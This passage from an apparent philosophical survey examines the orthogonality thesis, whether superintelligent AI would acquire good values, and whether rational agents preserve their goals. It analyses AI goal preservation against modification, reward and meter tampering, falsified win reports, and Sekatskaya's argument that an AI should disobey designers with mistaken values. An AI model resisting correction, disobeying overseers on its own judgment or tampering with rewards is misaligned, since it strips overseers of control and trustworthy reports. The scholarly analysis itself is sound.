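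A defender of the original argument could reply that if there are moral truths, this machine doesn't know them, because it makes no genuine moral judgments. It would then be missing a whole field of knowledge, and so would hardly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest. This reply has some force against anyone who uses Bostrom's broad 2014 definition. But on Dung's account the machine lacks a motive, and without one it could still predict every moral verdict that people reach and every argument they give.

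The defender would do better to drop internalism, which concerns the meaning of moral judgments, and make a causal claim instead. Perhaps a mind that really grasped how bad pain is, possibly by feeling some, would start to care about preventing it. Dung's discussion of amoralists doesn't rule this out. But this is a psychological hypothesis, and analyzing the word "ought" can't show that it is true of machines.

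### Machines that discover morality

Two papers from 2026 take seriously the idea that an AI might find moral truths for itself. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) compares ethics with mathematics. A correct proof is correct whether a human, an alien or an AI found it. If moral truths are like that, she argues, there is a "decent chance" that people and AI systems will come to agree about them. She claims only a chance because, even if moral truths exist, it remains unclear what they are and how anyone discovers them.

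She also gives the best reply to her own suggestion, which is that recognising an obligation doesn't compel anyone to fulfil it. Nobody can break a physical law, but free agents can break moral laws. If they couldn't, praising or blaming them would make no sense. An AI that is free in this sense could see what is right and do something else. If it does act on the moral truth it discovers, it will do so whether or not its designers like it. Sekatskaya thinks it would be morally obliged to disobey them if their list of values turned out to be mistaken.

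To explain why an AI with good values might keep them, she imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people caring about babies. Someone with a moral sense would refuse the pill even if it came with a reward and had no other consequences. She argues that an AI that wholeheartedly identified with its values might refuse to delete them for similar reasons. This is plausible, but a machine devoted to counting sand would presumably also refuse a pill that made it indifferent to sand. The thought experiment shows how an agent might keep good values, but it doesn't explain how a machine with bad values would acquire better ones.

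Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, expects a superintelligence to be better than people at working out what is right, intending to do it, and reflecting on its moral framework. People are swayed by how a question is framed and can't compare the results of many ethical theories at once, while a machine could correct for such biases and simulate the outcomes. People also give in to temptation, but a machine could put its ethical conclusions into a single utility function that governs everything it does, so that no lesser aim could override them. It could also keep a complete record of its moral decisions and search it for inconsistencies.

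Lu's account of moral reasoning is easier to accept than his account of moral intention. He defines a superintelligence as a system that outperforms all humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and he counts intending to do right as one of those tasks, which builds good intentions into the definition. A machine with a single utility function would not suffer from weakness of will, but that would not give it good intentions, since the function could value only sand. Lu says his framework depends on AI systems having moral capacities of their own. He also expects a superintelligence's ethics to differ from human ethics, both in its moral frameworks and in its actions, so even an AI that was sincerely moral by its own standards might not do what people hoped.

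Thinking about ethics might also leave a machine unable to act. In *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*, Corabi (2017) argues that a very knowledgeable AI will probably have more complicated motives than most writers suppose, and that there is a realistic possibility that conflicts between the goals it might adopt would stop it from acting at all. He draws no firm conclusions. Conflicting goals do sometimes paralyse people, but an agent that can say how much each goal matters to it can trade one off against another, as the island council's Plan B did when it divided the budget between scanners and mosquitoes. A machine that could not do this would be useless to its builders, who would probably keep adjusting it until it acted.

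## The view that abilities and values develop together

Most philosophers who argue about Caligula treat his goals and his skill at reasoning as separate, and disagree about whether the reasoning could correct the goals. Other writers doubt that the two are so separate. *Ethics on Neurath's Boat* quotes Aristotle's claim that nobody can be good in the strict sense without practical wisdom, or practically wise without moral virtue. Modern versions of this idea are mostly about how minds learn, so they don't depend on moral realism. If abilities and values develop through the same process, a superintelligence that wants only to count sand might be very hard to produce, even if there is no moral truth.

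### What counts as a paperclip

Petersen begins by asking what the goal of a paperclip maximiser would be. Do staples or C-clamps count as paperclips? Does a clip count if it is 20 nanometres long and too small to hold paper, if it is so flimsy that it would snap at the first use, or if it is an identical clip in a computer simulation? Does an object count if it looks like an ordinary paperclip but will never hold paper, because the machine is turning all the paper and people into more such objects? If a paperclip must have a reasonable chance of being useful, the machine is much less threatening.

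The builders of a paperclip-making machine could settle some questions about what counts as a paperclip in advance, but not all. If they showed the machine a sample and told it to make more things like that, they would still have to say whether "like" refers to the clip's shape, its history or the dust on its surface. Bostrom accepts that nobody could write out a goal such as human happiness in a programming language, and that a machine would have to learn it. Petersen thinks the same is true of any goal that is even a bit abstract. According to *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, deciding how to extend a concept to new contexts is a core part of philosophy, so a machine that had to work out what a paperclip is would be doing a little philosophy.

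A machine can learn an instrumental goal by testing it against a further goal. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives the example of AlphaZero, which played chess against itself for a few hours and learned to value its queen more than its knights. The standard was winning, and AlphaZero will sacrifice the queen to win. It is harder to explain how a machine could learn a final goal, which it wants for its own sake. If it has a reason to revise that goal, the old goal must have failed by some further standard, and that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary, like damage from a cosmic ray, and doesn't count as learning. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma". Häggström relied on the first half of it when he said that a paperclip maximiser that switched to protecting ecosystems had never had paperclips as its final goal.

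Yet people do seem to learn what they ultimately want. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge comes to value good cheer above money, and readers think he has improved, not just changed. Aristotle pointed out that calling happiness the chief good is a platitude until somebody says more clearly what it is. So even if Scrooge always wanted happiness, he still had to work out what it was. In doing so, he neither chose a means to an end he already understood nor swapped one end for another. Specificationism is the view that at least some practical reasoning works like this, with people starting from a vague end and filling it in until it is definite enough to act on.

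Petersen answers Hume's dilemma by arguing that overall coherence can guide this filling in. A coherence reasoner adjusts its beliefs, plans and goals to reduce the conflicts among them, and it can revise any of them. He compares this to planning the tables at a wedding, where the planner scores how well each pair of guests gets on and looks for the arrangement with the highest total. If one part of the paperclip goal requires clips shorter than 20 nanometres and another part rules them out, the machine has to give up one or the other. If it learns that a certain material doesn't exist, it drops the goal of making clips from that material. Its goals also affect what it learns, since a machine with the goal of making strong, light clips has a reason to study materials science.

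In his first paper, Petersen thought coherence was too formal to be a goal. In the second, he says one could call it the agent's true and fixed final goal. He thus seems to concede the point in Hume's dilemma that an agent needs such a goal. He also says that no agent could seek coherence for its own sake alone, because it needs some wants to start with, such as for food or images of paperclips.

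He illustrates how several simple wants might blend into a complex one with a decision that the theorist Howard Raiffa faced, whether to stay at Columbia University or move to Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored the two universities on ten objectives. Petersen imagines three, with invented scores:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Equal weights | Weights 5, 3, 2 | Weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
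| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

The choice depends on how the scores are weighted, which the scores themselves don't determine. Petersen thinks people agonise over such decisions because they believe some combinations really are better for them. He infers that they have another, vaguer value, something like happiness, which the simple values make up. He suggests building machines the same way, from many simple rewards.

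But the final goal a machine learns by seeking coherence depends on its rewards. In Petersen's own example, a machine is rewarded for the sight of a pile of paperclips, the feel of wire going in and the tinkle of clips landing on the pile. Petersen thinks these rewards together could give it the goal of actually making paperclips, not just looking at pictures of them. Such a machine would be a paperclip maximiser even though it learned its final goal by seeking coherence.

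An agent can also become coherent too easily, by changing its goals to fit its situation. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking. For example, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides it never wanted them. Similarly, a machine that is free to specify its own goal might settle on a meaning of "paperclip" that makes its existing pile look sufficient.

### From coherence to ethics

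Petersen argues that coherence leads to ethical conduct. A coherent agent makes plans that its future self will carry out, which is why Hortense, who is in conflict with her Tuesday self, seems incoherent. Software can copy itself or split, so a machine's future selves are not sharply distinct from its descendants. Bostrom himself suggests that such agents might be identified by the values they pass on, as "teleological threads". Petersen extends this idea to the machine's predecessors, arguing that a machine that gives its successors its own goals must recognize that its predecessors, including its human designers, aimed it at theirs. It can guess why people want paperclips, and will therefore make useful ones.

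Petersen considers a designer with bad goals, such as a mad scientist who wants revenge on the owner of an office supply store. He argues that she too belongs to threads that connect her with other people, so the machine will find no sharp line between her goals and theirs. It will end up seeking coherence among everybody's goals, which he thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

The backward step is the weakest. An agent has a reason to direct its successors, because they will bring about what it wants now, but this gives it no reason to serve its predecessors. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, and learning this doesn't oblige anyone to have more children. Petersen makes a similar point in his second paper, where he calls reproduction only the goal that nature imperfectly designed us to achieve. The step is more convincing while a goal is still vague, since the designers'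 intentions are then good evidence of what their instructions meant. Bostrom's example is a machine told to realise whatever values he has described in a sealed envelope. Such a machine would avoid harming people, since those values probably forbid it, but only if someone had built the machine to care about what is in the envelope.

The lack of sharp lines also isn't enough to support the last step. No sharp line separates a beach from the seabed, but the sand-counter can still count the sand on one and ignore the sand on the other. Coherence also doesn't determine how much weight a machine gives each person's goals. The machine could treat most of those goals as facts about what people will do, as Caligula presumably treats his victims' wish to escape.

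Petersen admits an exception for simple goals. If engineers could specify a paperclip's exact alloy, shape and size, the machine would have nothing to learn about its goal and "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, because his argument requires many plausible claims to all be true. Five independent claims that were each 80 per cent likely would all be true about 33 per cent of the time. In his second paper, he calls the comfort he offered in the first "pretty cold".

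### How children learn about people

The philosopher Peter Railton has a more empirical reason for thinking that ability and ethics belong together. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he suggests that there is a "root connection" between becoming fully responsive to evidence and becoming fully responsive to ethically relevant features of a situation, such as a harm or a betrayal. If so, engineers couldn't leave ethics out of a highly intelligent machine without damaging its ability to solve problems.

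Railton's model is the human infant. A baby can't check whether her eyes and memory are reliable before she uses them, because any check would have to use them. She has to trust them and correct her expectations when they fail. She has to treat other people the same way, because relying on them gives her the experience that could show her whom to trust. To predict what adults will do, she also has to represent what they see, want and believe, as well as how things look to her. By their second year, toddlers try to help strangers who are struggling with a task, even when no reward is promised. At three or four, children in a range of cultures question rules that they think are harmful or unfair. Railton concludes that children acquire much of their ethical competence the way they learn about causes and minds, with little explicit instruction.

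Railton also draws on informal polls of his students at the University of Michigan. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you beckon to a man who can't see it coming, so that he steps onto the track and his body stops it. In another, you can wave the five workers off the track, but a sixth man will follow your gesture onto it and die. Both actions save five people and kill one, yet 60 to 70 per cent of the students say you shouldn't beckon, and 70 to 90 per cent say you should wave. Most also say they would trust a roommate less if they learned that he had beckoned, but not if he had waved. Railton suspects that the students are considering what kind of person would do such a thing, using the same model of people that they use in everyday life.

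If he is right, moral judgment and social prediction rely on many of the same mechanisms. But a confidence trickster uses those mechanisms to deceive people, and a machine could have one ability without the other even if the two share mechanisms in people. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) makes this point about wisdom and intelligence, which may share computation and still be separable in a design.

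The evidence about psychopathy bears more directly on caring. Psychopaths tend to have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves. Railton rightly presents this as only suggestive, since one underlying deficit could make a person both callous and bad at planning. He acknowledges that people with "Machiavellian" personalities can be clever and successful, but answers that they take advantage of communities that more trustworthy people have built. Machiavellians tend to choose the purely self-interested strategy in experiments that test trust, and no known human community consists mainly of people who do so.

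Dung replies to Railton, as he does to Müller and Cannon, that a machine could understand morality without caring about it. He adds that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, a critic must show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Railton comes closer to showing this than Dung suggests, because curiosity and a readiness to cooperate are motivations as well as skills, and an infant without them would learn very little.

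Still, a machine could be curious about people without caring about them, and it could trust and cooperate only because doing so helped it learn things useful for counting sand. It might not even need to cooperate, since a machine that learns from books and conversations uses what cooperative people have already written down, much as the Machiavellian uses other people's trust. Railton's point about communities may show only that somebody had to be cooperative, not that the machine must be.

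Dung leaves open the possibility that only certain rewards can produce a system able to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. Engineers can train a system to pursue more or less any reward, provided, among other things, that the rewards don't come too rarely, but nobody knows whether this will hold for a system with such broad abilities. If it doesn't, the system's abilities will limit its goals indirectly. This would be the kind of connection Dung asks for, though the goals might be curiosity or efficiency rather than kindness.

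Railton ends by speculating that people are worth more to a superintelligence as partners "than as peons or fodder", and that it should be able to see this, especially if it has developed while working with them. Like the shopkeeper's politeness, this partnership would depend on people having something to offer. In his later *2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics*, Railton (2022) asked how far the kind of learning that enabled machines to master games and translation could take them in recognising moral issues.

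### Values that shift as intelligence grows

A critic could also argue that goals change as ability grows, without claiming that any ability requires a particular goal. Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) makes this argument against what Arbital calls the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that building an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than computing how to pursue that goal. Taylor takes this to imply that the shortest program for an agent is about as long as the shortest program for its intelligence and the shortest description of its goal combined.

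She contrasts this with a "diagonality thesis", which says that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases, and thinks both are false. In her view, much of what goes on in a mind is "oblique", meaning that more intelligence tends to change it without making all minds agree. This makes it different from both a pure belief, which would converge on one answer with more thought, and a pure value, which more thought would not change.

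One of her arguments uses the expected utility formula. Suppose two advisers must choose between scanners and sieves without knowing whether the year will be dry or wet:

| | Dry year | Wet year | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser's probabilities | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Scanners | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Sieves | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Second adviser's probabilities | 2/3 | 1/3 | |
| Scanners | 50 | 20 | 40 |
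| Sieves | 25 | 60 | 36.7 |

The second adviser thinks a dry year is twice as likely as a wet one, but cares half as much about what happens in a dry year. Each of its totals is two-thirds of the first adviser's, so the two always make the same choice. An observer who sees only their choices can't tell which of them has the unusual beliefs and which has the unusual values. Taylor infers that if the strong thesis is false of beliefs, it is probably false of values too.

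But the two advisers differ in a way that new evidence would reveal. Suppose both accept records showing that half of all years are dry. The second adviser now values scanners at 35 and sieves at 42.5, so it switches to sieves, while the first stays with scanners. Taylor considers this one of her weaker arguments and anticipates the reply that some part of an agent might stay fixed while its beliefs improve.

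To answer this, Taylor uses logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a betting market among computer programs and settling the bets as proofs come in. Some statements can never be proved or disproved. Their probabilities are a little like values because they needn't converge on any particular number, but also a little like beliefs because the algorithm keeps adjusting them to fit with everything else. If a machine represented what it cares about in this way, further thinking would change what it cares about. This describes one design well, but it doesn't show that engineers couldn't store a goal where further thinking wouldn't change it. Taylor argues, however, that simple attempts to separate beliefs from values tend to fail once a machine has enough computing power.

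Intelligent agents also change the concepts they use to describe the world. Taylor thinks paperclips matter most to minds of roughly human ability, and would seem an unnatural category to a mind that thought in terms of a better physics. Physicists can still use the concept of a paperclip, but nobody has yet found a satisfactory general way to translate an old goal into new concepts. Taylor adds that people who think longer about ethics notice more symmetries and adjust their values to respect them. For example, she says people are more likely to accept that a perfect computer copy of a person would be conscious if they have thought more about the question. That may be true, but people who choose to think about computer copies may have been unusual to begin with.

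Her conclusion is mainly about which minds are likely. She thinks her arguments cast doubt on even the weaker thesis, but even if a sand-counting superintelligence is possible, it could be an unlikely result of making a machine more intelligent. She guesses that values lie only about three degrees from the diagonal, though she says she isn't sure what question this answers. She also denies that her thesis implies that superintelligent machines will be morally good. Wei Dai wrote in a comment on her essay that aligning AI with human values seems as important as ever, unless all superintelligences end up with the same values.

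### Values as a guide to what is relevant

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that no mind could think effectively without a rich set of values. Living things have to keep rebuilding themselves to stay alive, so evolution has given them internal checks that rule out many fatal choices in advance. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it can kill the animal. Donald Campbell called these checks "vicarious selectors" because they stand in for natural selection, rejecting harmful choices before they cause death. In humans they range from pain and hunger to beliefs and social norms. Heylighen thinks that no single utility function could replace them all.

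He also thinks they solve the frame problem by determining what an animal ignores. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. There are 10^2000 ways to write a 500-word answer with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. No computer could examine them all. Heylighen argues that a machine that judged everything by one fixed goal would also have too many possibilities to examine. To remove every possible obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider an endless list of things, including hurricanes, termites, sunspots and nesting birds.

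Heylighen's chess example supports the opposite conclusion. AlphaZero can't examine 10^88 sequences either, yet it plays superbly with winning as its only final goal. It had to learn which moves were relevant, and it did so from the results of its games. A sand-counter might likewise learn that tides matter more than nesting birds. It doesn't need a list of every obstacle, just as a burglar doesn't need one before disabling the alarm. Heylighen can fairly say that the world is far more open than a chessboard. That makes relevance harder to learn, but it doesn't make relevance depend on moral values.

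Heylighen's case is more persuasive for language models, which learn by predicting text that people wrote. He expects them to absorb the writers' values along with their knowledge, because both affect which words are likely to come next. He sees zero probability that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would propose human flesh as a raw material, which is too confident. He supposes that the texts hardly ever contain criminal plans, but elsewhere he mentions the coups, poisonings and conspiracies that fill history books, and a model learns from those too. It may also absorb human values in a muddled form. According to *Value Entanglement* (2026), some language models conflate different kinds of good in their internal representations, which could distort their decisions in ways that are hard to predict.

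### Practices without a separate goal

Specificationists think that the line between means and ends blurs. *After Orthogonality*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, goes further and argues that rational people don't have goals at all. Instead, it argues, they take part in practices, such as mathematics, friendship or art, in which doing something well tends to bring about more of the same. The essay quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who thinks the best mathematics belongs to a larger story and leads to further good mathematics. The essay considers it artificial to ask whether a beautiful proof is valuable in itself or because it helps other mathematicians find more proofs. In its view, a mathematician tries to promote mathematics by doing mathematics, just as a kind person promotes kindness by being kind.

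The essay turns this into a rule for making decisions. An agent that values honesty gives each possible action one score for how honest it is and another for how much honesty it will lead to later. Both scores have an upper limit, and the second limit is lower, for example 10 and 3. Deceiving its developers today might allow an AI to stay honest for centuries, but the lie would score perhaps 1 + 3 = 4, while telling the truth would score 9 + 1 = 10. The agent would still choose a slightly less frank answer that did a lot for future honesty, because that would score 8 + 3 = 11. Without the limits, enough future honesty could justify any lie. *Aligning to Virtues* likewise proposes common-sense virtues such as integrity and kindness as a target for AI.

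The rule is sensible, but it governs how an agent pursues what it cares about, not whether that thing is worth caring about. Counting sand, for example, could be a practice in which careful counts attract apprentices, who invent better sieves and count more carefully still. An agent engaged in this practice wouldn't falsify its results, but it would still devote itself to counting sand. The essay also accepts that agents that simply maximise some outcome may be a natural type, so it recommends a different design without showing that intelligence must lead to it.

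It is also unclear where a practice ends. A mathematician who picks up a pen is presumably still doing mathematics, but an AI mathematician that takes over the Earth for computing power may not be. The essay says the prospects are good "but not simple", and proposes separate supporting practices for getting resources. It then raises the case of an AI marriage counsellor on Mars that might strip the Earth to help one couple. Its solution is for general virtues such as kindness and honesty to govern every other practice. The AI's good behaviour then comes from these virtues, which somebody has to instil. A reader's comment on The Gradient's *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Virtue* objects that this imposes human norms on machines from outside, which the essay says nobody should do to a practice.

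### What competition might select for

According to The Gradient's essay, practices can survive the pressures that training and competition put on an agent's values. When people succeed in spreading kindness by being kind, they strengthen the habit in themselves and in others. If a government protects democracy with a secret police, the police may gradually take over. The argument has some merit, but success also reinforces other habits, including ruthlessness.

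The philosopher Nick Land, whom Taylor credits with inspiring many of her thoughts, expects competition to favour power. On this view, survival, resources and greater intelligence begin as means to other ends, but selection gradually turns them into ends, because agents that want them for their own sake tend to win. The argument doesn't depend on whether paperclips or sand are worth pursuing. A paperclip maximiser has to keep translating its goal into new concepts as its science improves, which takes effort that a rival interested only in capability can put into growing. Ability and values would then be closely linked, and the result could be indifferent or hostile to people.

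Heylighen agrees that natural selection produces rivalry and a desire for dominance, but denies that AI has gone through such selection. People keep the systems that are useful to them, so he expects AI to be submissive, if anything, and worries more about chatbots that flatter people who hold dangerous beliefs. His argument relies on people choosing which systems to keep. If AI systems could copy themselves and compete for computing power without human approval, his own account of evolution would predict the drives he says they lack.

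Land's prediction holds only if competition continues and a useless goal puts an agent at a significant disadvantage. Neither is certain. An agent that wants to count grains of sand could postpone counting and spend all its resources on growth, just as a rival would, so its only disadvantage would be the effort of remembering its goal. And an agent that had beaten all its rivals could waste resources without being overtaken. Defenders of Land's view answer that staying in power would itself take constant thought and vigilance, but an agent that has to think hard to stay in power can still spend its surplus resources on a useless goal.

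## Whether an instrumentally rational agent would keep its goals

A machine that outgrew its rivals could still use its surplus resources to count sand, but only if it kept that goal. Bostrom, Häggström and Dung all expect a good planner to protect its final goals, because an agent that loses a goal is less likely to achieve it. If they are right, a sand-counting machine would get better at protecting its goal as it got better at planning, and greater skill would not improve the goal. If they are wrong, a very capable machine might drift away from a worthless goal, or just as easily from a good one.

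### Bostrom's argument and its exceptions

Suppose a technician offers to replace the sand-counter's interest in sand with an interest in seashells. According to Bostrom's argument, the sand-counter would decline because it can foresee that nobody would count the sand afterwards. It doesn't have to be proud of its goal or think the goal is good.

Bostrom considers goal preservation more fundamental, in a sense, than survival. People usually value survival for its own sake, but a program that can copy itself may not care which copy does the work. The sand-counter could accept deletion if an exact copy kept counting, but surviving would not help get the sand counted if it came to care about seashells instead.

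Bostrom allows that an agent may sometimes change its final goals on purpose. If other agents can see its goals, it might make itself value keeping promises for their own sake, so that others will trust it. Others may also care what its goals are, which gives it a reason to change them to please or frustrate those agents. An agent could also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming motivated by compassion. Finally, storing part of a goal may use resources that would achieve more elsewhere. Suppose an agent that wants to count grains of sand has a utility function with a long clause about grains that lightning has fused into glass. Storing the clause takes computing power that could count 1,000 more grains. The clause has a one-in-a-million chance of ever mattering, and would then affect the count by ten million grains. Its expected value is therefore only ten grains, so the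 agent deletes it.

In each of these cases, the change serves the agent's present goals. Even the agent that becomes compassionate gets something it already wanted. None of these agents gives up a goal because it notices that the goal is worthless.

People often seem happy to let their final goals drift. Bostrom suggests this may be because they don't know precisely what those goals are and want to be able to change their beliefs about them. This is sensible for anyone unsure what they want, and a machine with a vaguely specified goal might be similarly unsure.

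### The paperclip maximiser and the ultimatum

When Häggström's paperclip maximiser considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. In an invented example, keeping its goal gives it a 90 per cent chance of making a trillion paperclips (10^12) and a 10 per cent chance of making none because somebody shuts it down. If it switches, it will close its factories to protect the rivers, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its conservation work will need a billion paperclips (10^9) for paperwork. Keeping the goal leads to 9,000 times as many paperclips on average.

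Now suppose the more powerful machine promises the maximiser 10^17 paperclips if it switches goals and threatens to destroy it if it refuses. The machine can read the maximiser's source code, so the maximiser can't get away with pretending to switch. The maximiser is certain that the machine would carry out the threat, but thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that it would keep the promise.

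| Situation | Expected paperclips if it keeps its goal | Expected paperclips if it switches |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0.9 × 10^12 = 9 × 10^11 | 0.1 × 10^9 = 10^8 |
| Ultimatum | 0 | 0.5 × 10^17 = 5 × 10^16 |

The maximiser judges both rows by the same standard, but the ultimatum reverses its decision. So keeping its goals is one instrumental consideration among others, and a large enough bribe or threat can outweigh it.

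The result also depends on the maximiser's ambitions, since a more ambitious machine would need a larger offer before it gave up its goal. The Earth's mass is about 6 × 10^27 grams. A maximiser that hoped to turn all of it into one-gram paperclips would refuse the offer if it had even a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping the rival and succeeding, because that chance is worth 6 × 10^18 paperclips on average.

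Häggström notes that the example works under both causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for. It seems not to work under functional decision theory, a newer and controversial approach motivated partly by the idea that an agent could make itself immune to blackmail. Rivals have less reason to threaten the maximiser if they know it never gives in to threats.

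The example does not support the hope that intelligence improves goals. The rival happens to like ecosystems, but it could have ordered the maximiser to count sand, and the maximiser would have obeyed for the same reason.

### Whether a persuadable maximiser ever wanted paperclips

Häggström's answer to Lindenfors was that if an argument could do what the threat did, paperclips would never have been the final goal. He suggests the real goal was something like making paperclips until the machine found a goal that was worthier by some more fundamental measure. This can be a fair description. For example, a lodger who plans to stay until he finds a cheaper room hasn't changed his plan when he finds one and leaves.

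But one can describe any change of goal this way. If a machine makes paperclips for ten years and then grows roses after lightning strikes it, perhaps its goal was always to make paperclips until lightning struck. Goal preservation would then predict nothing. (Petersen's dilemma about learning final goals has the same structure.)

Häggström doesn't describe every change like this. He says the maximiser that gives in to the ultimatum really changes its goal, although one could equally say that its goal was always to make paperclips until a stronger machine ordered otherwise. He can reply that this maximiser switches in order to get more paperclips. He would then be making a claim that could be false: agents deliberately change their final goals only when the change serves the goals they already have.

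To test this claim, someone has to specify the agent's goal in advance. That is easy if a program keeps its utility function in a separate file, which anyone can read before and after. If the goal isn't stored separately, observers could record what the agent gives up other things to get, predict how it will respond to arguments, and admit they were wrong if it is persuaded. The claim is untestable only if its defenders identify the goal after the fact.

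Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, offer a similar redescription. Their machine has an internal meter that records its progress towards a goal, and it discovers that it can get a higher reading by tampering with the meter than by making progress. They conclude that people were mistaken about the machine's goal, which was a high reading all along. This redescription is more useful than the one about lightning because it makes a prediction that someone could check in advance, which is that such a machine should tamper with its meter as soon as it learns how.

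Redescribing the persuadable maximiser's original goal doesn't help the risk argument much either. If machines built to make paperclips commonly wanted paperclips only until they found something worthier, Müller and Cannon would have most of what they need for their objection, however the original goal was described.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take a means that the goal requires. Suppose the sand-counter counts sand on Monday, drops its goal that night, and leaves the sand alone on Tuesday. There seems to be no time at which it had the goal and neglected the means, because it was still counting on Monday and no longer wanted the count on Tuesday.

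They argue only that an agent doesn't violate instrumental rationality by dropping its goal. They don't predict that machines will do so, and keeping a goal usually does make an agent more likely to achieve it. Dropping the goal might still be irrational by the standards of ends-rationality, but Bostrom's argument relies only on skill at choosing means.

The timing problem fits a common philosophical account of means-ends coherence, a subject Brunero discusses in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*. On this account, rationality forbids intending an end while believing that some means is necessary for it and not intending that means. Someone who intends to run a marathon but refuses to train can become coherent by training or by giving up the marathon. Sergio Tenenbaum instead ties the requirement to what people are intentionally doing, which Brunero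 thinks is too narrow. On either view, the requirement seems to lapse once a person stops pursuing the end.

An obvious objection is that dropping the goal is itself an act, and the sand-counter performs it on Monday, while it still wants the count and can foresee that the sand will go uncounted. If it smashed its scanners on Monday, it would be irrational then, before any count had failed. Dropping the goal seems irrational for the same reason.

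Southan and colleagues answer that a sand-counter without scanners will still want the count on Tuesday but be unable to get it. A sand-counter that drops its goal sets itself up to fail at something it wants now, but it will no longer want the count when the failure comes.

On this answer, any irrationality would have to occur when the end goes unachieved, which seems to be the wrong time. Suppose a dying man wants above all for his garden to flourish after his death. He knows that the plants need watering, and a neighbour has offered to water them if he leaves her the key, but he can't be bothered to find it. When the plants die he no longer has any goals, so he never fails at a goal he has at the time. Yet he plainly neglected a means to his end while he was alive. The sand-counter that deliberately drops its goal on Monday seems to do much the same.

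An agent's goals can also change without any decision, however. The sand-counter's interest might fade overnight, as people's interests do. If it had no reason to expect this and no way to prevent it, it made no instrumental mistake on either day. An instrumentally rational agent has a reason to guard against changes to its goals that it can foresee, but it may not succeed.

### Coherence at a time and results over time

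Much of the disagreement comes from two readings of instrumental rationality, understood as taking suitable means to one's ends. If it requires only that an agent's attitudes fit together at each moment, the sand-counter may drop its goal, because its attitudes fit together before and after the change. If it requires the agent to choose whatever leads to the best results over the whole future, judged by its present goal, the sand-counter must keep that goal unless something like the ultimatum means that switching would serve it better.

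*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses the second standard. It represents an agent's situation as a tree that branches at each choice or chance event, and assumes that the agent follows the strategy with the highest expected utility over the final outcomes. It values each later part of the tree on the assumption that the agent will keep maximising the same utility function, so the goal is fixed from the start. To include the seashell offer, the model would need a branch on which an agent with a different utility function makes the later choices. That branch would score badly by the sand-counter's present utility function.

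The paper calls expected utility maximisation "undeniably a substantive assumption". Its author also doubts the popular defence that training or other pressures will eliminate agents that don't maximise because they are vulnerable to certain losses. Given the assumption, though, the claim that agents would preserve their goals holds up fairly well, and the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds that even agents with random desires are biased towards preserving them.

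Even an agent that maximises over time need not keep its goal, because it could judge the future by the goals it will have then. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove that this affects whether an agent keeps its goal. They imagine an intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the maximum score of 1.

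Suppose the program has ten games left. If it leaves its utility function alone, it will win nine of them. If it replaces the function, it will stop trying and win one. The three kinds of agent that Everitt and colleagues define would score these futures as follows, with one point for each win under the original function:

| Agent | How it scores the future | Leave goal alone | Replace goal | Choice |
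|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 9 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming that it will play as it does now | 9 | 9 | Either |
| Realistic | By its present function, allowing for how the change would affect its play | 9 | 1 | Leaves it alone |

The hedonistic agent adopts the easy goal. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, and might be hard to stop. The ignorant agent doesn't see that the command would affect its play, so it might damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent protects its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that an optimal agent of this kind never changes itself in a way that makes it act worse by its original utility function. It may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. The proof also doesn't rule out the agent tampering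 with the chess program to report wins that never happened.

Bostrom's argument therefore depends on the agent foreseeing what self-modification would do and judging the result by its present goal. Foresight is part of instrumental intelligence, so a more capable machine should have more of it. But a hedonistic agent could have just as much foresight and use it to find the goal that is easiest to satisfy. Skill would not lead either agent towards a better goal.

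An agent can also choose actions by its present goal without planning for changes to that goal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that moves rocks to a goal area because its reward function rewards rocks. If the function later changes to reward diamonds, the agent removes the rocks to make room, wasting much of its work even though it acted coherently at every step. An agent that planned for such changes would, under the paper's assumptions, have a reason to preserve its original reward function.

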